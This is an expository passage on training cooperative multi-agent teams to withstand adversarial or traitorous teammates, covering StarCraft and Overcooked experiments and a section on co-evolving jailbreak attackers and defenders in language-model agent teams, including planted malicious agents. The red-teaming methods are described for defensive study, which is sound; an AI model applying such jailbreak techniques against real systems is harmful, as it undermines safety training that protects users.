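They also found that an adversary can do harm without deliberately obstructing its teammate. An agent trained with a copy of itself scored 240, but only 4.6 with an adversary that walked round the kitchen anticlockwise. The agent had learned to expect clockwise movement, so the two blocked each other. An attacker that always forces its victim's lowest-rated action would not necessarily find this clash.

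Populations of cooperative partners can prepare agents for these clashes. In *PopGen* (2026), adding a fourth partner to the training population improved performance with new partners in Overcooked by 34 per cent. The study also found a tension between diversity and competence, because the comparison method with the most competent partners also had by far the least diverse.

### Co-evolution in teams of language models

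Language-model researchers have recently begun to train attackers and defenders together. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an attacker writes jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, and a defender learns to refuse them. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies this approach to agents that use software tools, and evolves the tasks along with the attacks.

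*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended co-evolution to teams of three language-model agents. The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples of jailbreak writing. Attackers and defenders then train together by reinforcement learning. Attackers earn reward when the team's final output is harmful, and defenders earn it for being safe and solving their task. The defenders' reward gives safety twice the weight of the task in the first half of training, and the weights are reversed in the second.

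Each agent's update depends on how its reward compares with the average for its side in the same episode:

$$\hat A_k=r_k-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}r_j$$

where $G$ is the group of attackers or defenders to which agent $k$ belongs. Pan and colleagues report that this baseline stabilised training. Taken literally, however, the formula gives zero to every defender when they all fail equally, and always gives zero to a lone attacker. Agents would then learn only from differences within their own side.

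In one of their three tests, they make a randomly chosen agent malicious by adding harmful traits to its instructions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of episodes with a harmful final output, followed by the percentage of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. All the teams use a model with 7 billion parameters, and the inspector is an extra agent that checks messages.

| Who can communicate | Untrained team | Team with inspector | AdvEvo-MARL |
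|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent with the next | 21.8 / 40.4 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 1.0 / 19.1 |
| Two agents, summarised by a third | 16.8 / 27.0 | 8.9 / 12.9 | 6.9 / 24.4 |
| Every agent with every other | 33.7 / 43.1 | 3.0 / 17.8 | 0.0 / 2.6 |

AdvEvo-MARL had the lowest rate of harmful final outputs in all three arrangements, but in two of them the inspector was better at preventing unsafe behaviour before the final output. Pan and colleagues write that their method kept the share of unsafe agents below 35 per cent across all their tests, but their results include a rate of 50 per cent for the smaller model.

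The planted agent may also be an unusually weak adversary. It appears to run the same safety-trained model as its teammates, so it may refuse to carry out its adversarial role. If the second figure includes the planted agent, which is a third of the team, a rate of 2.6 per cent means that even this agent rarely behaved unsafely. An adversary running a different model would be a harder test.

Replacing a fixed pool of attack prompts with evolving attackers reduced the rate of harmful outputs by 12 per cent in the malicious-teammate test, but only marginally in the other two tests. Late in training, the attackers' prompts became less similar to the original pool and the defenders became more robust. Pan and colleagues suggest that the more diverse prompts made the defenders more robust, but both diversity and robustness could simply have increased with more training. *Evo-MARL* (2025), an earlier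 version of the approach, reports difficulty stabilising training with adaptive attackers.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) examines how attackers can also become less diverse during co-training. Its attacker writes 16 prompts for each harmful request and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The update subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four prompts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, whether the successes use different tricks or the same one.

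## Training against coordinated attacks on several teammates

ROMANCE's attackers override one member at a time, so the others can compensate. For example, if an attack sends a marine into enemy fire, nearby teammates can learn to step in front of it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* observes that teams trained this way are still vulnerable to an attacker that targets those teammates next. It describes such an attack and a training method, WALL, that exposes a team to it.

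### How the Wolfpack attack picks its victims

At a chosen step, the attack picks one member $i$ uniformly at random and makes it take the action that most lowers the team's estimated value, $Q^{tot}$. For the next $t_{WP}$ steps, it does the same to $m$ other members, the followers, while the first victim acts freely again. An episode contains at most $K_{WP}$ such attacks, so the number of attacked steps is

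$$K=K_{WP}\,(t_{WP}+1)$$

The main experiments use $t_{WP}=3$, so two attacks take up eight steps.

This budget counts steps, not changed actions. On the map MMM, where $m=4$, one attack can change $1+3\times4=13$ actions, and two can change 26. One of ROMANCE's attackers can change only eight in the same number of steps.

The followers are meant to be the members that would come to the victim's aid. The method finds them from the critic:

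1. It computes how much the first attack lowers the team's value, $\Delta Q^{tot}=Q^{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})-Q^{tot}(s,\tilde{\mathbf{a}})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the planned joint action and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ the changed one.
2. It works out how one learning step that reduces this loss would alter the values of every other member $j$:

$$\tilde Q^j=Q^j-\alpha_{lr}\,\frac{\partial\,\Delta Q^{tot}}{\partial Q^j}$$

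3. It converts the old and new values into action probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities.
4. It picks the $m$ members whose probabilities change most:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{follow-up}}=\underset{\mathcal{N}'\subset\mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\},\ |\mathcal{N}'|=m}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}'}D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Soft}(Q^j)\,\Vert\,\text{Soft}(\tilde Q^j)\right)$$

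Suppose a member has two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the hypothetical learning step changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is about 0.087. If a second member's probabilities change only to 0.55 and 0.45, its divergence is 0.005, so the attack targets the first member.

In one battle on MMM, the initial attack stopped agent 8 from shooting and made it walk forward. The selection rule picked as followers the unit that healed agent 8, one that guarded it, and two that were shooting at its attackers, and agent 8 died. Picking the four nearest members instead would have left the healer and the guard free.

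The rule makes less sense for VDN. VDN adds up the members' values, so the terms for members not under attack are the same in both halves of $\Delta Q^{tot}$ and cancel, and the published formula gives all of those members a divergence of zero. But the attack worked well against VDN teams, so the code may treat the value of the planned action as a constant. Every member's value would then rise by the same amount, and the rule would favour members that are undecided between actions, whether or not they could help the victim.

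### Choosing the moment

The damage from an attack that starts at step $t$ is the total loss of estimated value over its whole length:

$$\Delta Q^{WP}_t=\sum_{l=t}^{t+t_{WP}}\Delta Q^{tot}_l$$

Measuring this by trying an attack at every step would be slow. A transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, therefore learns from recorded battles to predict the next states and observations. From these predictions, the planner estimates the damage of attacking now and at each of the next 19 steps. It attacks now with probability

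$$P_t=\frac{\exp(\Delta\hat Q^{WP}_t/T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19}\exp(\Delta\hat Q^{WP}_l/T)}$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the planner more likely to choose the most damaging moment. If the estimated damage is 2 at the current step and 1 at each of the other 19, the planner chooses the current step with a probability of 28 per cent at $T=0.5$, the setting used in the experiments. The probability is over 99 per cent at $T=0.1$ and 12.5 per cent at $T=1$.

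WALL trains a team with ordinary QMIX updates on episodes that contain these attacks. It needs no separate attack policy because it uses the team's own critic to choose victims and actions, and these choices change as the team learns.

### How WALL performed

The tests used six StarCraft maps and five random seeds. All teams started from the same kind of pretrained QMIX model and trained for three million steps. The table gives win rates in percent, and the first two columns of results are averages over all six maps.

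| Training method | ROMANCE's attackers, six maps | Wolfpack, six maps | Wolfpack, 3m | Wolfpack, 3s_vs_3z | Wolfpack, 8m | Wolfpack, MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 69.6 | 39.4 | 31.0 | 84.4 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| RARL (one attacker) | 77.9 | 52.5 | 31.1 | 90.0 | 14.2 | 51.1 |
| RAP | 81.5 | 58.5 | 37.5 | 95.4 | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| ROMANCE | 87.5 | 59.1 | 34.8 | 98.6 | 28.6 | 48.8 |
| WALL | 93.6 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 99.8 | 83.6 | 95.0 |

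Only WALL had trained on Wolfpack attacks, so its 34-point lead over ROMANCE under that attack mostly shows that ROMANCE's training didn't prepare teams for it. WALL had also trained on longer attacks than it faced in the test. On 8m, MMM and 1c3s5z, the training episodes allowed twice as many attacked steps. Even training on random attacks gave 63.5 per cent, more than any of the three methods with learned attackers.

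The result against ROMANCE's attackers is better evidence, because ROMANCE was already familiar with them. WALL still won 93.6 per cent of battles, compared with ROMANCE's 87.5 per cent. But the two methods' attacks are closely related and differ only in which agents they target and when. WALL's attack makes a victim take the action that most lowers the team's value. Because QMIX combines values monotonically, this is also the victim's own lowest-valued action, which is the one ROMANCE's attack makes it take.

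The Wolfpack attack isn't always stronger than ROMANCE's attackers. On 3s_vs_3z, plain QMIX won 84.4 per cent of its battles under the Wolfpack attack and 72.4 per cent under ROMANCE's attackers. But on 3m, the Wolfpack attack cut ROMANCE's win rate to 34.8 per cent, although the teams are too small for more than one follower. The damage there cannot come from striking several members at once, but may come from the order or timing of the strikes.

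The pattern held for two other value-decomposition algorithms. Under the Wolfpack attack, VDN won 44.1 per cent of battles without WALL and 91.0 per cent with it. QPLEX, which can represent more kinds of team value than QMIX, won 33.1 per cent without WALL and 92.6 per cent with it.

On 8m and MMM, WALL's developers replaced parts of the attack one at a time. Choosing followers by distance or attacking at random moments produced weaker attacks and less robust teams. Selecting the first victim for maximum damage, rather than at random, also made teams less robust, although it made the attack slightly stronger on MMM. A random first victim gives the team practice with a wider range of attacks.

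In recorded battles on 8m, the unattacked marines on a WALL team spread into a wider line, which dispersed the enemy's fire, and healthier ones moved forward to shield the first victim. A plain QMIX team lost all its units under the same attack.

### Hiding the two halves of a team from each other

A year later, Lee and colleagues, largely the same research group, dropped the lowest-value rule. Their method, IBAL (interaction-breaking adversarial learning), instead attacks the influence that members have on one another. It measures this influence by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities $X$ and $Y$, given that $Z$ is already known, the definition is

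$$\mathcal{I}(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

where $H(X)=\mathbb{E}[-\log p(X)]$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two marines each attack one of two enemies with equal probability. If they always attack the same one, seeing one marine's choice removes all doubt about the other's, and the mutual information is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If they choose independently, it is zero.

IBAL splits the team into groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ and divides the influence of $G_2$ on $G_1$ into two parts:

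$$\mathcal{I}(o^{G_1}_{t+1},a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t)=\mathcal{I}(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\,a^{G_2}_t\mid a^{G_1}_t,\tau_t)+\mathcal{I}(a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the history so far. The observation term is large when $G_2$'s actions affect what $G_1$ sees next, and the action term is large when the two groups' actions are correlated.

To reduce the observation term, the attack masks selected entries of each member's observation by setting them to zero. A network learns to predict a member's next observation from its history, its own action and another member's action. An entry carries information about the other member if its prediction gets much worse when that member's action is swapped for one from a different recorded step. The attack masks the $L$ entries whose predictions worsen the most. On 8m, with one marine separated from the other seven, the masked entries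 were the ones that described the seven.

Scoring entries one at a time ignores any overlap between them. Lee and colleagues justify this with an upper bound, but their proof assumes that conditioning on another variable can never raise mutual information, which is false in general. For example, one of two independent fair coin flips gives no information about the other, but once you know whether they match, either flip determines the other. The measured overlap was close to zero on two small maps, so scoring entries separately seems harmless there.

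The action attack uses a second network, which predicts what $G_2$ will do. For each action open to a member of $G_1$, it compares the prediction made with knowledge of that action to the one made without it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p(a^{G_2}\mid a^{G_1},\tau)\,\Vert\,p(a^{G_2}\mid\tau)\right)$$

The attack then forces the action that changes the prediction least. If a marine's attack on an enemy raises the predicted chance that its allies attack the same enemy from 0.5 to 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37. If a retreat leaves the prediction at 0.5, the divergence is zero, so the attack makes the marine retreat. In the recorded battles on 8m and MMM, the forced actions were retreats. On MMM, even the medivac, the team's healer, moved away from its wounded allies.

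In theory, the action term should already be zero without an attack. Each member chooses its action from its own history, so once all the histories are known, one member's action doesn't help predict another's. The networks may find a link because they predict imperfectly from those histories, or because the recorded battles come from policies at different stages of training. The score is therefore better understood as a learned guide to which actions usually occur together than as an exact measure of influence.

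Training proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, IBAL draws a number $k$ uniformly from 0 to $K$, where $K$ is now the largest allowed group size, at most half the team. It puts $k$ random members in $G_1$ and the rest in $G_2$.
2. At every step, it masks the observations of both groups so that neither sees the other.
3. The members choose their actions from what they can still see.
4. With probability $P_{act}$, it replaces the actions of all the members of $G_1$.
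5. The team carries out the resulting joint action. QMIX and the two prediction networks learn from the recorded steps.
6. If the average win rate $\bar\sigma$ is at least 80 per cent, IBAL raises the upper limit on the attack probability:

$$P^{max}_{act}\leftarrow\min(1,\ 1.1\,P^{max}_{act})$$

IBAL draws $P_{act}$ uniformly between $1/K$ and this limit. With $K=4$, raising the limit from 0.25 to 1 takes 15 increases, each of which happens only when the team is winning. With $K=1$, the setting on 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, the lower end of the range is already 1, so $P_{act}$ stays at 1. On those maps, half of the training episodes are undisturbed. In the other half, one member loses control of its actions for the whole battle while it and its teammates cannot see one another.

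### Results under the interaction-breaking attack

Lee and colleagues trained every team for ten million steps, so the figures for WALL differ somewhat from the earlier ones. The table shows percentage win rates.

| Map | New attack: QMIX | New attack: ROMANCE | New attack: WALL | New attack: IBAL | Wolfpack: WALL | Wolfpack: IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 70.1 |
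| 3s_vs_3z | 6.2 | 39.2 | 26.2 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| 2s3z | 3.1 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 78.7 | 92.7 | 83.4 |
| 8m | 7.3 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 88.4 | 85.5 | 79.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 18.8 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| MMM | 0.0 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 88.7 | 95.6 | 84.4 |

WALL's average falls from 92 per cent under the Wolfpack attack to 14 per cent under the new attack, about the same as ROMANCE's. IBAL averages 86 per cent under both, although it never trained on Wolfpack attacks. WALL still has a clear lead on four maps under the Wolfpack attack. Against ROMANCE's attackers, IBAL averages 93.5 per cent and WALL 91.7 per cent, and on most maps the difference is within the reported errors.

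The earlier methods may have collapsed partly because the new attack is larger. The Wolfpack test on 8m disturbs four steps and changes at most ten actions. The new attack can hide teammates at every step and, with four members in $G_1$, changes an average of one action per step. ROMANCE and WALL had also never trained with altered observations. However, training against small, gradient-based changes to observations did not help much, and agents trained this way won at most 24 per cent of battles on any map. A test with equal attack budgets would show how much of the damage comes from targeting the links between members.

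The way the attack hides information also affects IBAL's win rate. When Lee and colleagues trained IBAL with random noise instead of zeros in the same entries, its win rate fell from 88.4 to 78.1 per cent on 8m and from 88.7 to 71.9 per cent on MMM. They describe this as a test with one unit disabled, but the scores for zeroing match IBAL's results under the new attack.

IBAL also improved MAPPO, which has no value decomposition for an attack to exploit. On 8m, under the new attack, MAPPO won 4.7 per cent of battles without IBAL and 95.0 per cent with it. In Level-Based Foraging with ten agents, plain QMIX succeeded 56 per cent of the time and IBAL succeeded 95 per cent of the time. The gains were smaller on SMACv2, where IBAL won between 33 and 50 per cent of battles and plain QMIX won between 5 and 11 per cent. None of these extra comparisons included WALL or ROMANCE.

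IBAL also trains faster than the earlier methods ROMANCE and WALL. Ten million steps took an average of 56 hours with IBAL, compared with about 100 for each of those methods and 47 for plain QMIX.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) found in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that attackers can stop agents from cooperating by making them perceive their surroundings inconsistently with one another. The attacks were effective across 22 environments, even though the attackers could see only the agents' observations or had no access at all.

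IBAL's training still leaves out an important kind of traitor, one that lures its allies away. Its action attack looks for the action least connected with what the other group does, which usually means leaving. The traitor in Li, Guo and colleagues' four-marine battle could lure its allies only because they responded to its movements, so an attack that minimises influence would tend to avoid this tactic.

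### Why attacking too many members stops learning

Both methods work best with attacks of moderate strength. On 8m, WALL's teams were most robust with three followers, and learning deteriorated with four. Results on that map also got worse with more than two Wolfpack attacks per training episode, or with follow-up attacks longer than three steps. On MMM, which has ten units, teams tolerated four followers and four attacks. Attacks that were too few or too short also left teams less robust, because the members got too little practice.

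The likely reason is a lack of learning signal, which worst-case training can also cause in Level-Based Foraging. With four followers on 8m, only four marines act freely against eight enemies during the follow-up steps. If the team loses no matter what those four do, their choices hardly affect the reward. A larger attack also makes more members take actions they did not choose, so the recorded battles contain less evidence about how well their own choices work.

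IBAL's experiments show a similar limit. Lee and colleagues varied the maximum group size and tested the trained teams with one unit disabled. On 2s3z, which has five units, a maximum of one worked best, and larger groups made it harder to learn a robust policy. On 8m, results stayed good up to a maximum of four. This is consistent with WALL's trouble with four followers on the same map, because IBAL attacks a group of four in only one training episode in five, and early on the attack may change the group's actions on as few as a quarter of the steps.

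Masking eight observation entries per separated teammate worked best on 2s3z, and masking five worked best on 8m. Masking more removed too much information for the agents to learn well. On 8m, teams were more robust when the attack probability rose with the win rate than when it was fixed. Tying the probability to the win rate makes the attacks harder only once the team can cope with the current ones.

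## Treating a teammate's loyalty as hidden information

WALL and IBAL train agents to cope when some teammates are under attack, but not to identify which ones, and the right response often depends on that. A marine that backs away from a fight may be wounded and need cover, or it may be deserting, in which case the others should fight on without it. Bayesian methods give each agent an explicit belief about the probability that each teammate is a traitor, based on everything the agent has seen, and the agent acts on that belief.

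### Bayesian games and unfamiliar partners

The economist John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games in 1967 to analyse situations in which players lack information about one another. Each player has a type, which covers everything private that affects its choices. Before play begins, a chance move draws the types from a probability distribution known to everyone, called the prior, and each player learns only its own type. A player who doesn't know an opponent's type can then use the prior to work out how likely each type is, and choose the action that does best on average.

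Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, added states and time to this model. They wanted to build an agent that can join a group without any agreement on roles or signals, a problem known as ad hoc teamwork. In their version, a type is a complete program of behaviour, which may itself learn or change over time. The agent doesn't know the true types, so its designer supplies a list of hypothetical ones. After the history $H^t$, the probability that player $j$ has type $\theta_j$ is

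$$\Pr(\theta_j\mid H^t)=\frac{L(H^t\mid\theta_j)\,P(\theta_j)}{\sum_{\theta'_j}L(H^t\mid\theta'_j)\,P(\theta'_j)}$$

where $P$ is the prior. The likelihood $L$ is the product of the probabilities with which that type would have taken each of the player's past actions. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected long-term payoff, averaged over the types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call this procedure Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA).

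In Level-Based Foraging, HBA used only a few hypothetical types, yet it completed tasks more efficiently and with a wider variety of partners than three learning algorithms did. It also played repeated games against visitors at a public science exhibition. It won significantly more often than they did at rock-paper-scissors, and it steered them towards mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

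*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) distinguishes the types an agent has on its list from the types that really exist. The formula can only divide probability among the listed types. If a saboteur resembles none of them, the probability goes to whichever type best fits the saboteur's actions, which may be a loyal one.

### Loyalty as a type

Partners in ad hoc teamwork usually share a goal. Li, Guo and colleagues adapted the model to teams in which one member may have the opposite goal. At the start of an episode, a chance move draws a type vector $\theta$, with $\theta_i=0$ if member $i$ is loyal and $\theta_i=1$ if it is adversarial. The types then stay fixed. At each step, an adversarial policy $\hat\pi_i$ replaces the actions of an adversarial member, so the action that member $i$ carries out follows

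$$\bar a_i\sim(1-\theta_i)\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_i)+\theta_i\,\hat\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_i,\theta)$$

The reward and the next state depend on these executed actions. The adversary knows the whole vector $\theta$, while a loyal member has to infer its teammates' types from its own history $h_i$.

In the battle with four marines and at most one traitor, $\theta$ has five possible values, one for no traitor and one for each marine who could be the traitor. The model reduces to an ordinary Dec-POMDP if $\theta$ can only be all zeros, and it describes the assumption behind M3DDPG and ROMAX if every entry is 1.

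Let $V_\theta(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$. Li, Guo and colleagues distinguish two goals for the team:

$$\text{ex ante:}\quad\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\right]$$

$$\text{ex interim:}\quad\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid h)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\right]$$

Ex ante and ex interim methods both optimise against the most harmful behaviour of each possible traitor, and differ only in how they weight the possibilities. Ex ante optimisation uses the prior throughout the episode, while ex interim optimisation uses the belief given the history so far.

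### What one observation is worth

Suppose a teammate is a traitor with probability 0.1. An agent that relies on the teammate gets a reward of 10 if the teammate is loyal and −10 if it is a traitor, while an agent that acts alone gets 4. Before deciding, the agent sees whether the teammate helps with a small task. A loyal teammate helps with probability 0.9 and a traitor with probability 0.3.

If the teammate helps, the probability that it is a traitor falls to

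$$\frac{0.1\times0.3}{0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.9}\approx0.036$$

If the teammate doesn't help, the probability that it is disloyal rises to 0.44. Relying on it is worthwhile only when this probability is below 0.3, so the agent relies on a teammate that helped and acts alone otherwise.

| What the agent does | Payoff if loyal | Payoff if traitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst | 4 | 4 | 4 |
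| Uses the prior only | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Uses one observation | 9.4 | −0.2 | 8.44 |
| Knows the type | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |

Using the prior instead of assuming the worst doubles the average payoff. The observation adds 0.44, about a third of what perfect knowledge would add. The average rises to 8.63 after two observations, 8.95 after three, 9.13 after five and 9.32 after ten.

A planner could get the same benefit without a separate belief by choosing in advance what to do after each possible observation, so as to maximise the average under the prior. It would arrive at the same rule and the same 8.44. The ex ante agent defined above earns less because it keeps using the prior weights after evidence has arrived. A policy with memory could therefore learn to use the evidence without calculating a probability of betrayal.

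### When the belief finds the traitor

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, ex interim play weakly dominates ex ante play against the worst-case adversary, meaning that it earns at least as much whatever the teammate's type. The last row of the table shows the limiting case, where the agent knows the type. It earns the same as an agent using only the prior when the teammate is loyal, and 14 more when the teammate is a traitor.

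The result doesn't hold before that limit. After a single observation, the agent earns more on average than it would from the prior alone. With a loyal teammate, however, it earns 9.4 instead of 10, because one loyal teammate in ten happens not to help and the agent wrongly abandons it. Short episodes leave little time to correct such mistakes. If the agent faced the same choice at each of four steps, with one new observation between steps, its average payoff per step would be 8.50. The theorem also compares only the reward still to come from a given state, so it excludes earlier losses from when the agent was still uncertain.

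The theorem assumes a finite number of types, a prior above zero for each type, and agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and act optimally on them. The prior must be above zero because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The proof concludes that the belief converges to the true type, but this also requires that different types lead to different observations, which the theorem doesn't state. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) notes that, without such an identifiability condition, learning can be exponentially hard when an agent faces one of several hidden environments.

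A traitor can break this condition by imitating a loyal teammate. In the example, the odds that the teammate is a traitor start at 1 to 9. Each refusal to help multiplies them by 7, and each act of help divides them by 3. If the traitor helps exactly as often as a loyal teammate, both factors become 1, and the agent's belief that it faces a traitor stays at 0.1 however long it watches. The average payoff falls back to 8.

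An agent that doesn't expect imitation does even worse. If it still assumes that traitors help with probability 0.3, it abandons loyal teammates that fail to help once, as before, but now trusts nearly all the traitors. Its average payoff is 7.6, less than if it had ignored the observation. A learned belief has the same weakness if the attackers in training never imitated loyal teammates.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy rely on a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer with a more modest conclusion. If the prior gives some probability to every type that can occur, a player's predictions of future play eventually become correct. An agent facing an imitator can correctly predict a 10 per cent chance of betrayal at the decisive moment and still be unable to tell whether this teammate will betray it.

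A traitor that imitates a loyal teammate has to help the team until it betrays it. Suppose each act of help earns the team 1 point. Helping with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3 then gives the team an extra 0.6 points per step, so a betrayal that loses the team 14 points cancels the gains from about 23 steps of imitation. Longer episodes therefore protect a team when the harm from any one betrayal is limited, but they offer less protection in a battle decided by a single moment.

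Assuming that types never change can also make the agent slow to react when a teammate is compromised. If an intruder takes over a teammate that has already helped ten times, the teammate can refuse to help seven times in a row before the agent stops relying on it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy reweight the evidence over time so that HBA can recognise a change in type quickly.

Sun and Wang's result that mild attacks can hide the danger of stronger ones holds even if the learner knows which member is compromised, so knowing this may not be enough. Their algorithm doesn't try to identify compromised members and needs no prior. Over $K$ episodes, its total shortfall grows as $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for how much weaker the attacks it faced were than the worst possible ones. This guarantee assumes a planning step that nobody has shown can be computed in polynomial time.

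### Why the team may have to randomise

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of either kind exists if the players may randomise and the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite.

A matrix game in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments shows why a deterministic equilibrium may not exist. Two agents play 100 rounds, each choosing between two actions. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. Two loyal agents can agree on a fixed pattern and score every time. If one agent is a traitor and the other keeps to the pattern, the traitor can spoil every round. If the loyal agent chooses at random instead, the traitor can spoil only half of the rounds on average. With 1 point per round, that guarantees an average total of 50, which matches the best score under attack that the researchers give for this game.

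Randomising with a loyal partner would lose half of the 100 points, so the agent needs to know whether its partner is loyal. A traitor gains little here by imitating a loyal partner. If the agent can see the result of each round, a traitor that spoils a round reveals itself, and the agent can randomise from then on. If the traitor keeps cooperating, the team earns a full point per round, compared with half a point from random play.

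### The robust Harsanyi-Bellman equation

To act on a belief, an agent needs to know how much reward to expect from an action given that belief. Li, Guo and colleagues define this value for the executed joint action $\bar{\mathbf a}$:

$$Q_i(s,\bar{\mathbf a},b_i)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\hat\pi}\ R(s,\bar{\mathbf a})+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\bar{\mathbf a},s')\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid h'_i)\sum_{\bar{\mathbf a}'}\bar\pi(\bar{\mathbf a}'\mid h',b',\theta)\,Q_i(s',\bar{\mathbf a}',b'_i)$$

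Here $b_i$ is agent $i$'s belief, and primes mark the next step. The calculation starts with the reward just received. For each possible next state, it updates the belief and averages over the possible type vectors. For each vector, $\bar\pi$ combines the loyal members' policy with the traitor's. The maximum and minimum select the team policy that performs best against the most harmful adversary.

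Applying the equation repeatedly leads to the same solution from any starting estimate, because each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.95$, a hundred applications reduce the error to less than 1 per cent of its original size. The proof assumes that beliefs take finitely many values, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so a table-based version would have to round the beliefs.

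### Training with EIR-MAPPO

Li, Guo and colleagues turned this into a learning algorithm, EIR-MAPPO (ex interim robust MAPPO). Its loyal agents share one policy network, which receives a belief as an extra input. Training runs as follows:

1. The algorithm draws the types. With probability 0.5 there is no traitor. Otherwise one of the $N$ members, chosen uniformly, is a traitor for the whole episode.
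2. At each step, a belief network turns each agent's history into probabilities for the types. The loyal members act on their histories and beliefs, while the adversarial policy controls the traitor.
3. After the episodes, the belief network learns from the true types, and the critic learns from the rewards.
4. The adversary's policy moves to lower the team's reward.
5. The loyal policy moves to raise the reward, but only in one iteration out of every five or ten.

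In the four-marine battle, each marine is the traitor in one training episode out of eight. A marine that knows it is loyal should therefore start with a 57 per cent probability that there is no traitor and a 14 per cent probability that any given teammate is the traitor.

Exact Bayesian updating would require the policies of all the other agents, which an agent doesn't have in deployment. The belief network approximates it. It is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. For each member's type it minimises the binary cross-entropy

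$$-\theta\log p_\xi(\theta=1\mid h_i)-(1-\theta)\log\left(1-p_\xi(\theta=1\mid h_i)\right)$$

where $\xi$ are the network's parameters. If the member is a traitor, a prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.3. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive. During training the simulator supplies the true type, and in deployment the network has only the history.

The critic learns by temporal-difference learning, which compares its estimate for one step with the reward received plus its estimate for the next:

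$$\left(R(s,\bar{\mathbf a})+\gamma\,Q_\psi(s',\bar{\mathbf a}',b'_i)-Q_\psi(s,\bar{\mathbf a},b_i)\right)^2$$

Li, Guo and colleagues print this loss with the signs of the two $Q$ terms reversed. The error is probably only in the text, because a critic trained on the printed loss would learn the negative of the expected reward.

The loyal policy and the adversary then follow the same kind of gradient in opposite directions:

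$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i,b_i)\,Q_i\right],\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[-\theta_i\,\nabla\log\hat\pi_i(\hat a_i\mid h_i,\theta)\,Q_i\right]$$

The factors containing $\theta_i$ make sure that only the policy that controlled a member learns from that member's actions.

The adversary should learn quickly enough to stay near its best reply while the team's policy changes slowly. In theory, a higher learning rate for the adversary achieves this, but Li, Guo and colleagues found that higher rates could make training unstable, so they used equal rates and updated the adversary more often. They prove that training converges to an ex interim equilibrium if a globally stable equilibrium exists and every state and action occurs infinitely often under every type. Neural-network training on StarCraft isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

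### How EIR-MAPPO performed

Li, Guo and colleagues ran experiments on the matrix game, a Level-Based Foraging task with four agents on a 12-by-12 grid, and the battle of four marines against three. They turned off collisions in the foraging task, so a traitor couldn't block its teammates' paths, which is one of the simplest forms of sabotage and the one that antagonists relied on in the ARTS factory.

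The experiments compared EIR-MAPPO with MADDPG, M3DDPG, plain MAPPO and RMAAC, a method designed for noisy observations. They also included EAR-MAPPO, an ex ante version with the same adversarial training but no belief about teammates' types. Another team, True Type, received the real types instead of a belief. An adaptive attacker then trained against each team while the team's policies stayed frozen.

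Under these attacks, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward Li, Guo and colleagues consider achievable in each environment: 50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It also did about as well as True Type, so the agents seem to have inferred most of what they needed to know. Without attacks, it performed similarly to plain MAPPO, although Kazari and Dán did not find this in a different foraging task.

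In recorded battles, without a belief about their teammates' loyalty, EAR-MAPPO's marines sometimes retreated skilfully but split their fire between two enemies. In one battle, the traitor advanced as if to help, and two half-healthy marines responded by falling back, which exposed a weaker ally that the enemy killed immediately. EIR-MAPPO's marines, which had such a belief, concentrated their fire, and a healthy marine moved forward to shield two that were badly hurt.

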